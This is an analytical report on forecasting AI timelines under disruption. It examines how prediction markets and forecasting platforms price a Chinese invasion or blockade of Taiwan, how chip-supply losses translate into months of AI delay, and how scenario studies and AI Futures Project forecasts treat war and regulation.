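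This condition is about whether AGI arrives, whereas the one in the AI Impacts survey is about disruption. A panelist who thinks a war might delay AGI from 2040 to 2060 should give a later year. One who thinks a catastrophe might prevent AGI should give a lower probability that it arrives and leave the year unchanged. Combining the panel's 80% chance that AGI arrives with the 50% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2050 gives a chance of roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050, so someone who remembers only "2050" will overestimate the panel's confidence.

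Predictions of what a panel will agree on can also be mistaken for predictions of what will happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier question that asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. People reported the answers as the probabilities of those descriptions coming true. Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 30% chance and that everyone would recognise it. The panelist should then expect the share choosing "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%, and should answer 0% if asked for the most likely share.

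Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, has a long-running question on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The question has no clause about disruption, so users' forecasts should allow for every possibility. But a system that a government built in secret during a war would not count until it was publicly announced. Readers also can't tell whether a particular user considered a conflict over Taiwan before choosing a date.

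### Combining conditional forecasts

A forecaster can account for a possible disruption by estimating its probability and its effect separately. For example, she might give a certain kind of AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 without a disruption and a 20% chance with one. If she thinks a disruption has a 25% chance of happening, her overall forecast is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%.

Disruption can also speed up AI development. A government at war might pay for data centres and waive the rules that slow their construction. If a fifth of the possible disruptions would raise the chance to 70% instead of lowering it, the overall forecast becomes 0.75 × 50% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.05 × 70% = 45%.

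In the first version, raising the chance of disruption from 25% to 35% lowers the forecast by only three points. People who disagree strongly about the chance of a war may therefore disagree much less about when AI will arrive. The same ten-point difference matters more to a company that would lose all its chips in that war.

The formula is simple, but the numbers are easy to get wrong:

- The 25% should cover only disruptions early enough to matter. A war that begins in the last month before the deadline will hardly affect the result.
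- If the forecaster had already allowed for war in her 50%, she would be counting it twice.
- Because rapid progress can provoke new restrictions, a few quiet years are a sign that progress has been slow, and the 50% should be lower than if the two were unrelated.

Some platforms collect conditional forecasts directly. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave an invasion of Taiwan by 2035 a 10% chance if China first disavows the use of force and a 41% chance if it doesn't. A government willing to disavow force would probably be less inclined to invade in the first place, so the difference between the two forecasts is not an estimate of how much the promise itself would reduce the risk.

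Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, which link a distant outcome to earlier events through a series of conditional forecasts. Its researchers then compared questions by their value of information, meaning how much knowing the answer would help forecast that outcome.

The most dramatic forecasting question isn't always the most useful. Suppose the forecast of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is 39.45%, and there is a 5% chance that China disavows an invasion. A disavowal would lower the forecast by 29 points, but the far likelier outcome, no disavowal, would raise it by less than two, so the average change is about three points. Now suppose Taiwan's 2028 election is an even bet, and the chance of an invasion is 45% after one result and 30% after the other. Either result would move the forecast by 7.5 points, so a planner would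 learn more from the election.

### The chance of a war over Taiwan

Forecasters have published more numbers on a war over Taiwan than on any other shock. On Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. In January 2026 a new trader spent about $37,000 on some 270,000 shares in a Chinese invasion by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). The trader paid about 13.7 cents a share, close to the 13% chance the site was showing. By May the chance had fallen to 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reported a 15.5% chance in June of an invasion by the end of 2027.

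Metaculus has separate questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (casens 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*) and a blockade (Metaculus 2023, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan*). Manifold, where people trade with play money, has markets on an invasion before 2027 (*Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*) and before 2030 (*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*).

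| Platform | What counts | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Invasion | End of 2026 | 7% | May 2026 |
| Manifold | Large, sustained invasion or occupation, excluding blockades | End of 2026 | 7% | 9 May 2026 |
| Polymarket | Invasion | End of 2027 | 15.5% | 16 June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | End of 2027 | 10% | 18 November 2025 |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion, as judged by Metaculus | End of 2029 | 32% | 9 May 2026 |
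| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | End of 2029 | 40% | November 2025 |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | End of 2034 | 70% | November 2025 |

Metaculus lists its forecasts by year, but each year marks a deadline at its start. It settled the 2025 part of both questions on 1 January 2025, so "2028" means before the start of 2028. The 0.4% listed under "2026" in November 2025 therefore covered only the last six weeks of 2025, not the risk during 2026.

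Metaculus and Polymarket give fairly similar probabilities of China invading Taiwan by the end of 2027, once the deadlines match. American officials also think an invasion is unlikely before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their reasons include delays in China's military preparations, an anti-corruption campaign in its armed forces and Beijing's hope for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. They think the danger could rise afterwards if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again. However, "unlikely" could mean 2% or 20%, so nobody will be able to measure how accurate the officials' forecast was.

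Forecasts have mostly fallen over the past year or so. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 fell from 20% in July 2025 to 10% that November. A constant monthly risk would have lowered the estimate only to about 17% over those four months, so the forecasters' views, or the mix of people forecasting, must have changed. Older Manifold prices implied a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. On Polymarket, the chance fell from 13% to 7% between January and May 2026, but most of that drop can be explained by a third of the year having passed.

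Market prices for unlikely events can also stay too high for long periods. In June 2026, a share that paid $1 if China did not invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 cost about 84.5 cents. A trader who thought the true chance of an invasion was only 8% would value it at 92 cents. Buying it would bring an expected return of less than 6% a year, which is little reward for tying up money in a risky bet, so such traders may not correct the price. Others may knowingly pay too much for shares that pay out if China invades because the payout would offset losses elsewhere, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

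Inside information can make prediction market prices more accurate, though it creates other problems. dnoticias.pt reports that US authorities arrested a soldier on suspicion of using secret information after an anonymous trader bet on the fall of Venezuela's president hours before American forces captured him. A $37,000 bet on Taiwan raised the same suspicion, but a large bet may only reflect one person's confidence.

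### When is a blockade a blockade?

Most of the invasion forecasts would not count a blockade, which could stop chip exports without a landing. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* reviewed published forecasts and found that in all of them a blockade was more likely than an invasion. The Metaculus figures fit this pattern. A chip buyer who looks only at the chance of an invasion therefore leaves out what may be the greater danger.

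Definitions matter even more for blockades than for invasions. Metaculus counts an invasion only if China has sent at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule, and observers could probably agree on whether that had happened. For its 2027 contract, Polymarket accepts official confirmation from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or a permanent member of the Security Council, or a consensus of credible reporting, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*.

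On 30 December 2025, China closed several zones of sea and air around Taiwan for live-fire exercises. Traders in the Manifold market *China blockades Taiwan in 2025* argued over whether this was a blockade. One trader thought China had not physically stopped any ships, because they had probably stayed away, and pointed out that news organisations were calling the exercises a simulation. But a shipping company would have had to wait or change course whether or not this counted as a blockade. A longer exercise could delay chip exports for weeks and still count as "No" on a forecasting platform.

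At the other extreme, a question can cover an event too small to interrupt chip supplies. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) covers an accusation that Chinese military personnel landed without permission on the Pratas Islands, a remote group that Taiwan controls. In March 2026 forecasters put the chance of such an accusation at 23%. Taiwan's government could make it without a landing having taken place, or keep quiet about a real one. The question is useful as a warning sign, but its 23% and the 7% for an invasion refer to very different dangers.

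### Breaking a scenario into short questions

A policymaker might want to know whether the United States and China are heading for a technological split, but a crowd of forecasters can't usefully forecast this because nobody could agree on whether it had happened. In November 2026, for example, the US government restricted rented computing power and also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so people could have defended saying that the split had become either worse or better.

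Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set up Foretell, a crowd forecasting platform, in 2020. Its researchers started with a broad scenario, listed the trends that would make it more likely, and looked for published statistics that measured each trend. The crowd then forecast those statistics over a few months or years. If the forecasts for several statistics departed from past trends in the same direction, the researchers took this as a sign that the scenario was becoming more likely.

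For the scenario of a technological split, suitable questions would be how many AI chips Malaysia will import next quarter, or whether BIS will publish a rule on remote access by a certain date. Anyone could look up the answers, but someone still has to decide which indicators are relevant to the scenario and how much weight to give each. For example, a fall in Malaysian imports could mean that American controls are working, or that Chinese companies are getting enough chips at home.

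Foretell moved to a research laboratory at the University of Maryland and became INFER. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, now runs it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) similarly groups questions on US-China tensions, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips.

Questions with short time frames give forecasters quick feedback. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one on whether China will invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. It is a rolling question, so forecasters could learn from 20 separate results over ten years, while a single ten-year question would give them one. In December 2025 the crowd put the chance at 1%.

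RAND's figure is hard to reconcile with the 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 on Metaculus. If the risk were the same in every half-year, 40% would mean about 6% in each. RAND's question covers more kinds of attack, so its figure should be higher, but it is only a sixth as large. Both could be right if the risk is low now but rises steeply later, as the American officials suggest it might after 2028. Otherwise, one of the forecasts is wrong. Only 90 people contributed to the Metaculus blockade forecast, compared with 886 for its question on an invasion.

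Nobody can yet say whether answers to the short-term questions predict the broad scenarios, because too few scenarios have clearly come true or failed to. RAND's crowd could forecast each half-year very well and still give little warning of a war that developed over ten years.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Metaculus has resolved the parts of its Taiwan invasion and blockade questions that expired at the start of 2025, both as "No". Its scoring gives 0 points for a steady 50% forecast and 100 for complete confidence in the right answer. The crowd's combined forecast scored 90.6 on the invasion question and 92.9 on the blockade question (Metaculus, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan*, 2023), equivalent to steady forecasts of about 6% and 5%. It beat the typical participant's forecast on both questions.

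High scores from a few years without a war can't show whether the crowd's forecasts were more sensible than an unthinking 1% forecast. Someone who gave an invasion a 1% chance would have earned 98.5 points, and would outscore the crowd every year until a war began. The 1% forecast would then score about −564, compared with about −299 for the crowd. A single war in 34 such questions would cancel that person's advantage.

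Policy forecasts are easier to test in principle because governments often publish new rules. But too few questions on AI chip exports or AI law have closed and had their scores published to show whether crowds forecast them well. Elections have a longer record, and dnoticias.pt notes that Polymarket's traders favoured Trump in 2024 when most public polls had Kamala Harris ahead. However, this is a single result, and a coin toss would have had an even chance of getting it right.

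How a policy question resolves also depends on its wording. A Metaculus contest included a question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order in 2026. President Trump's June order on voluntary model reviews may well count, but the letter that forced Fable 5 offline was neither a law nor an executive order. A forecaster could have scored well by predicting the order without foreseeing the letter, which mattered far more to Anthropic's customers.

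A second round of questions on Chinese AI chips, which Metaculus ran to support the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has a similar problem. Some questions were about whether a Chinese company would order a large number of chips from China, the United States or an American ally. Orders are easier to check than computing power, but an order for H200s could have made the answer "Yes" even if the chips never got past Hong Kong.

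Another question in that round, on whether a frontier Chinese model will appear before 2027, closes within weeks. "Yes" is a reasonable answer given Kimi K3, but the result will depend on how the organisers define "frontier". It also won't show which chips Moonshot used.

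## Models that turn a chip shortage or a war into a delay

Many Metaculus users expect a blockade of Taiwan, but anyone who does still has to estimate how far it would set back AI progress. The simplest models compare the compute the world has after a shock with the compute it would otherwise have had. More complex models add a rule for how compute turns into better AI, and much of the disagreement is about that rule.

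### The arithmetic of a temporary shortage

Suppose the world's installed compute, meaning all the AI chips in working use, starts at 1 and doubles every year. Companies normally add 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, which brings the stock to 4. If a shock halves new supply in both years, they add only 0.5 and 1, and the stock reaches 2.5. It would normally have reached 2.5 about 8.1 months earlier, so that is the delay. (The lag in years is log₂(4/2.5) = 0.68.)

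Whether the delay then shrinks depends on how supply recovers. If factories return to their old path, they add 4 units in the third year, and the stock reaches 6.5 units instead of 8. The delay falls to 3.6 months, and to 1.7 months a year later. But if supply grows only in proportion to the smaller stock, perhaps because companies with fewer chips earn less and order less, the delay stays at 8.1 months.

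To return to the old path, factories that made 1 unit in the second year of the shortage would have to make 4 in the third, when they normally only double their output each year. They might manage this after a licensing dispute, which leaves the factories standing, but they could not after a war that destroyed them.

Slower growth does more harm than a one-time loss. If supply still doubled every year but was permanently half of what it would otherwise have been, the lag would never exceed 12 months. If the stock grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, it would fall another five months behind every year.

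This arithmetic leaves out at least three things, including the fact that some new chips only replace old ones that owners retire. If owners retired 10% of their chips each year, the two-year shortage would cause a delay of 8.8 months instead of 8.1, although they would probably keep old chips running longer when they couldn't buy new ones.

Companies can also move chips from one use to another. A laboratory that normally trains models on 25% of its chips could make up for the whole shortfall in training by raising that share to 40%. Its customers would face higher prices or slower service instead.

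The largest omission is better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same chips. Suppose better algorithms make each chip 3.5 times as useful every year, whatever happens to chip supply. Combined with the doubling of hardware, this gives a sevenfold yearly gain, and the two-year shortage would set AI back by only 2.9 months. However, researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

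### Does AI slow down in proportion to compute?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates, under stated assumptions, how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by task horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

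In the model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithm quality *A*, so *Y* = *F*(*AC*). Algorithm quality increases at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent *β* allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and *λ* measures how much algorithms benefit from extra experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times that of *E*.

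If both kinds of compute grow together, and the horizon has grown steadily while compute grew steadily, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's. Halving compute's growth rate would then halve the horizon's. A task that is five doublings of the horizon away would take 70 months to reach instead of 35.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Compute explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and test, or 95% after adjusting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. Doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. But these are only two families, the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

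The paper then applies the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. At 50% reliability, AI reaches one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches them seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

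These delays come from a lasting slowdown, which the paper attributes to spending plans, not to any war. A temporary shortage has a smaller effect. In the simple version of the model, the 8.1-month lag in compute eventually causes an equal lag in AI, because worse algorithms add to the loss of chips. That is nearly three times the delay when algorithms improve independently of compute.

Researchers also find better algorithms by thinking, which an appendix to the paper takes into account. It cites estimates for OpenAI in which researchers' work contributes about two-thirds of algorithmic progress and experiments the rest. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. On the same estimates, the two-year shortage would cause a delay of roughly six months, provided companies kept hiring as fast as before. A plausible range for the delay from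 this shock is therefore three to eight months, which is wide given that the estimates all assume the same shortage of chips.

The independent-algorithms figure is the less certain end of that range. The 3.5-fold yearly improvement is the paper's own estimate, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The 2.9 months would become 4.1 months at the lower limit and 1.3 months at the upper.

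The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. If AI takes over most AI research before a shortage begins, the shortage might cause a much shorter delay than the model implies. The delay could also be longer, because thousands of AI systems doing research would need chips to run on.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its own model of AI progress, now gives less weight to task horizons as a measure of that progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that people strongly disagree about whether, and how much, horizons will grow faster than exponentially as compute and algorithms improve. If horizons do grow that fast, their growth is no longer proportional to compute growth, and Whitfill and colleagues' dates for long tasks are probably too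 late.

Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that converts a path for compute into a path for the horizon. A user could enter a two-year shortage instead of OpenAI's spending plan to see what the proportional rule implies for that shock.

### The odds of derailment before 2043

Some forecasters skip the number of months and estimate the chance that a shock makes AI miss a deadline. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), the deadline is 2043 and the target is demanding: AI that can do nearly all human tasks at a cost of no more than $25 an hour. The estimate multiplies the chances of ten steps, five of which consist of avoiding something that would derail development:

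| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

The probabilities of avoiding each of the five derailments multiply to about 38%, which leaves a 62% chance that some shock derails AI. The paper's full estimate of the chance that AI meets the deadline is 0.4%, and removing all five derailment steps would raise it only to about 1.1%. Most of the pessimism comes from the other steps, such as a 16% chance that computing becomes cheap enough.

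A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that multiplying probabilities this way requires independent events, and that many of these are positively correlated. For example, a war can cause a depression, but the two together derail AI development only once. If the five percentages were estimated without considering such links, the chance of avoiding all the shocks could range from 15%, if no two ever happened together, to 70%, if the rarer ones happened only alongside the most common.

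Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The 70% for war is therefore the chance that war does not derail AI development, given that neither regulation nor AI itself has already done so. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but they are hard to estimate because few people can say how much their forecast of a war should change after learning that governments did not regulate AI heavily.

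A longer critique in the same discussion called the estimate "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it requires too many separate things to go right. Progress in one area can make up for a setback in another. If algorithms turn out to need far fewer chips than expected, for example, a war that destroys chip factories does less damage. The reply was again that the probabilities are conditional and already allow for such offsets.

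Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count a delay as "derailment" if it pushes AI past 2043. They expect losing TSMC to delay AI by a handful of years, not to make it impossible. If AI would otherwise arrive at a random point in the last ten years before the deadline, a five-year delay would make it late half of the time. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the same delay would still leave eight years to spare. The 30% risk from war therefore depends on expecting AI to arrive close to the deadline anyway, and does not apply to forecasts of AI by 2030.

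Critics also thought the estimate exaggerated the industry's dependence on TSMC. Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its graphics processors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that to switch, Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to get out of contracts with other customers. Engineers would have to redesign the chips for Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and fix the early defects. The industry would also have to build more factories, since Apple and TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity.

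Each of these steps takes time, but a company could take several at once. The length of the delay also depends on when a war begins. If an AI boom had already filled Samsung's factories with Nvidia's orders, there would be little spare capacity to move to.

### What a war over Taiwan would remove

TSMC's 70% share of contract chipmaking revenue covers chips of every kind. In 2024, Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for making advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, according to 自由財經's *「黃金螺絲」卡全球經濟 ! 外媒認證 : 台灣超重要「1原因」絕不能出事*, a Chinese-language summary of research by Bloomberg Economics. If that supply were cut off, AI companies would probably lose more than 62% of their new chips at first, because TSMC makes Nvidia's leading ones and does much of the packaging.

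The table uses the same arithmetic to show the delay from different losses. It assumes that installed compute would have doubled every year and that the surviving supply keeps growing at the normal rate.

| Share of new AI chips lost | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years | Lag after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 62% | 6 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 19 months | 36 months |

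Wartime supply might not keep growing. If factories outside Taiwan made a tenth of a unit every year and never expanded, the lag after five years would be 53 months. Expanding the surviving factories is therefore worth more than it appears from the table.

TSMC's plants in Arizona and Intel's American factories would be the main fallback in the United States, but their production would be disrupted too. In Bloomberg's war scenario, factories outside Taiwan also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging supplies. Losing Taiwan would also remove 31% of the supply of less advanced chips. A server needs many cheap chips besides its AI processors, and a builder who lacks one of them can't finish it.

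Estimates of recovery time range from less than two years to more than a decade. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction, from a discussion, that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

These figures measure different things. A competitor might match TSMC's best manufacturing process in 20 months and still have far too few factories to replace its output. But AI companies could outbid phone and car makers for the remaining capacity, as chipmakers outbid other users of helium in 2026, so the AI industry would probably recover well before the chip industry as a whole.

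Skilled people may take longer to replace than buildings. Part of TSMC's advantage reportedly comes from what a small number of engineers know. They could help start factories elsewhere if they escaped Taiwan, but if they were trapped or killed, even a competitor with the right machines might struggle to make enough working chips.

Bloomberg Economics has published the best-known estimates of what a conflict would cost the wider economy. In January 2024, it estimated that a war would cost $10 trillion, about 10% of world GDP, and a blockade $5 trillion, about 5%, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024).

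A February 2026 update modelled five scenarios, from war to reconciliation. A war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in the first year, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. A blockade would cost 5.3%. In June, Bloomberg put the cost of a war at more than 8%, including about $2 trillion in the European Union, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026).

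In the February war scenario, GDP falls by 40% in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. South Korea matters to AI out of proportion to its size because it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

These estimates can't be converted directly into months of AI progress. They include trade unrelated to AI, such as ordinary cargo shipped through the Taiwan Strait. They also cover only the first year, while the delay to AI depends mainly on how fast production recovers after that. And the figure of 6.6% of American GDP greatly understates the damage to a company that can no longer buy most of its chips.

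Bloomberg's scenario includes a possible crash in AI shares, a financial risk that calculations of chip supply alone leave out. A laboratory that relies on investors could then lose its funding and its chip supply at the same time. It might be unable to afford the chips that Samsung or Intel could still make, and supply would return to its old path more slowly.

### Which country would keep more compute

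*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage over China. China depends on Taiwan too, and the US government would almost certainly stop selling China chips and crack down harder on smuggling. American companies also start with far more chips. The AI Futures Project considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, though it says it is unsure of the true figure.

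An invented example shows how a country can stay ahead and still lose much of its lead. Suppose American companies have six times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both stocks have been doubling every year. A war cuts off 90% of new American supply, leaving only chips made in Arizona or by Intel, but only 50% of new Chinese supply, because China makes the other half at home. After two years, the American stock has grown from 6 to 7.8 and the Chinese stock from 1 to 2.5. American companies now have about three times as much compute as Chinese ones, down from six times.

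The example may be too favourable to China. The 50% is based on TrendForce's projection of the share of China's market that domestic chips will hold, but Chinese factories would also lose foreign equipment, spare parts and maintenance. Chinese companies would probably also lose access to the chips they rent abroad. If the United States bombed Chinese chip factories, which might happen if TSMC's were destroyed, America's larger stock of chips would be an even greater advantage.

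However, China could gain by capturing TSMC's factories and persuading its engineers to run them. According to the post, this is unlikely because the employees would be reluctant to cooperate and either side might destroy the factories first. Even intact factories would depend on machines and supplies from abroad, which foreign governments could withhold.

China could also gain through negotiation. It might blockade Taiwan or seize an outlying island, then offer to back down in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's chips. An American president who didn't expect AI to become very powerful might think this a small concession for peace. A short crisis might therefore leave China with a more favourable share of chips than a long war would, even though the crisis would destroy less.

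*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, describes one scenario in which a Chinese victory combined with economic warfare bursts the American AI boom and leaves China's AI industry in first place by 2030. It gives no probability for this scenario. The post usefully links chips to finance, since a large stock of American chips helps less in a race if the owners go bankrupt, although a government could buy or commandeer the chips.

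### Would war bring a crash programme?

Governments at war sometimes spend heavily on a new technology, as the United States did on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. A war over Taiwan could prompt American or Chinese leaders to do the same with AI. Money would not quickly replace lost chip factories, but a government could concentrate the chips already in the country.

If three equal laboratories combined their compute, the joint project would have three times as much as each had before. That equals 19 months of growth at the normal rate of doubling, about the same as the delay from losing 90% of new chips for two years. A government could add more compute by diverting chips from ordinary commercial use.

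So a war could speed up the most advanced project while leaving much less AI for everyone else. Combining the laboratories would also have disadvantages that chip counts don't measure. The laboratories would no longer compete by trying separate ideas, secrecy would make results harder to share, and foreign researchers might have to leave.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war over AI would be ugly, with secret state projects, assassinations, attacks on data centres and little room for safety research or coordination between the two countries. But it adds that effective sabotage by both sides could cause a long delay. A data centre is a large, fixed target, and the drone strikes in the Gulf in 2026 showed that a state may be willing to attack one.

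There is hardly any evidence on which effect would be stronger. Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave an 18% chance that a war would bring powerful AI sooner, but the market was tiny and used play money. One participant reasoned that the war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the chip shortage. But a short war may also destroy few factories, so both effects would be weaker.

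The timing of a war probably matters more than its average effect. If war came while officials still regarded AI as an ordinary industry, they would have little reason to start a crash programme, and the chip shortage would be the main effect. If it came when one laboratory seemed close to automating AI research, a government would have a strong motive to start such a programme and enough existing chips to run it.

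### Forecasts that assume no interference

The AI Futures Project, best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, also publishes regular forecasts of AI milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

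In August 2026, the project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028.

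This short calculation doesn't include chips, so a war would affect it only if the forecaster changed the doubling time by hand. The project's full model does include compute and research staff, and AI Futures Project has said that both grow more slowly in later years of the forecast. That covers an ordinary slowdown, like the one in OpenAI's spending plans, but not a sudden loss of supply.

The August update also clarified what the dates mean. Earlier supporting documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for non-technical causes of delay, but they had not thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They have now agreed that their forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. They give government intervention to slow AI down as an example of what this excludes. It presumably also excludes war, which is another non-technical cause.

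The forecasters still make personal adjustments to the model's output. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thinks the model's forecasts are too confident, and lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. They call some of the adjusted forecasts "all-things-considered" views, which could mislead readers because the adjustments don't account for wars, export bans or new laws.

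*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written before this clarification, criticised the project for leaving out conflict. The post accepts that a model may ignore outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should say so clearly and, if the shocks are likely enough to matter, estimate their probability. The August update makes the omission clear but gives no probability for such shocks.

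The post also objects to how AI scenarios treat war when they include it. In AI 2027, China considers attacking Taiwan only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But China wanted control of Taiwan long before the AI boom, and could act for reasons unrelated to chips.

This criticism is stronger against forecasts of powerful AI in the 2030s than against a forecast of 2028, because a war has more years in which to come first. A war that began in early 2028 might come too late to stop an Automated Coder that companies were about to train on chips they already had, though it could still slow all later development.

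Conditional forecasts are useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A forecast that already accounted for its decision would be hard to use. The project says it finds the conditional version more informative. Its model now simulates the leading company's training run, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available compute. The same simulation could be used to estimate the effect of a wartime loss of chips.

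A company planning for 2030 needs the unconditional figure, which it can roughly calculate by factoring in its own estimate of the risk of conflict. If there were a 20% chance of a conflict early enough to matter, and such a conflict would cut Halstead's 60% to 30%, the overall chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 would be 54%. The 20% and 30% are guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that the chance of a conflict is zero.

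## Scenario studies and policy games

A planner who distrusts every published estimate of the chance of war can still describe several possible futures and work out what to do in each. Scenario studies do this in writing. In policy games, people play officials or company heads and have to make decisions before they know how events will turn out.

### Building a set of scenarios

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios for how AI might develop by the early 2030s. The think tank also explained its method, so readers can check the choices behind the scenarios.

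The team first listed 25 developments that could change the course of AI. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They include:

- whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast
- whether a very large open-weight model is available
- whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one
- whether the United States and China have each launched a project worth over $10 billion to beat the other
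- whether at least 20 countries have agreed on binding limits on advanced models

Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those containing a pair or trio of outcomes that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't automate AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough to race over. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. The rule is debatable, since the US government was restricting AI chips for security reasons in 2022, when AI could do little research.

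Under another rule, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China is under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development. This makes sense if the leader is American, but the rule also discards futures in which a Chinese company is a year ahead, because the United States would then have no lead.

The team also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, considering them plausible but less relevant to policy. The number of bad endings therefore doesn't show how likely one is, and the team decided against giving probabilities.

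The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups and wrote a year-by-year story for each. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed an arms race would lead to open conflict, but the comments persuaded it that a long standoff was also possible, so it wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The British government used the same basic method for its AI scenarios for 2030.

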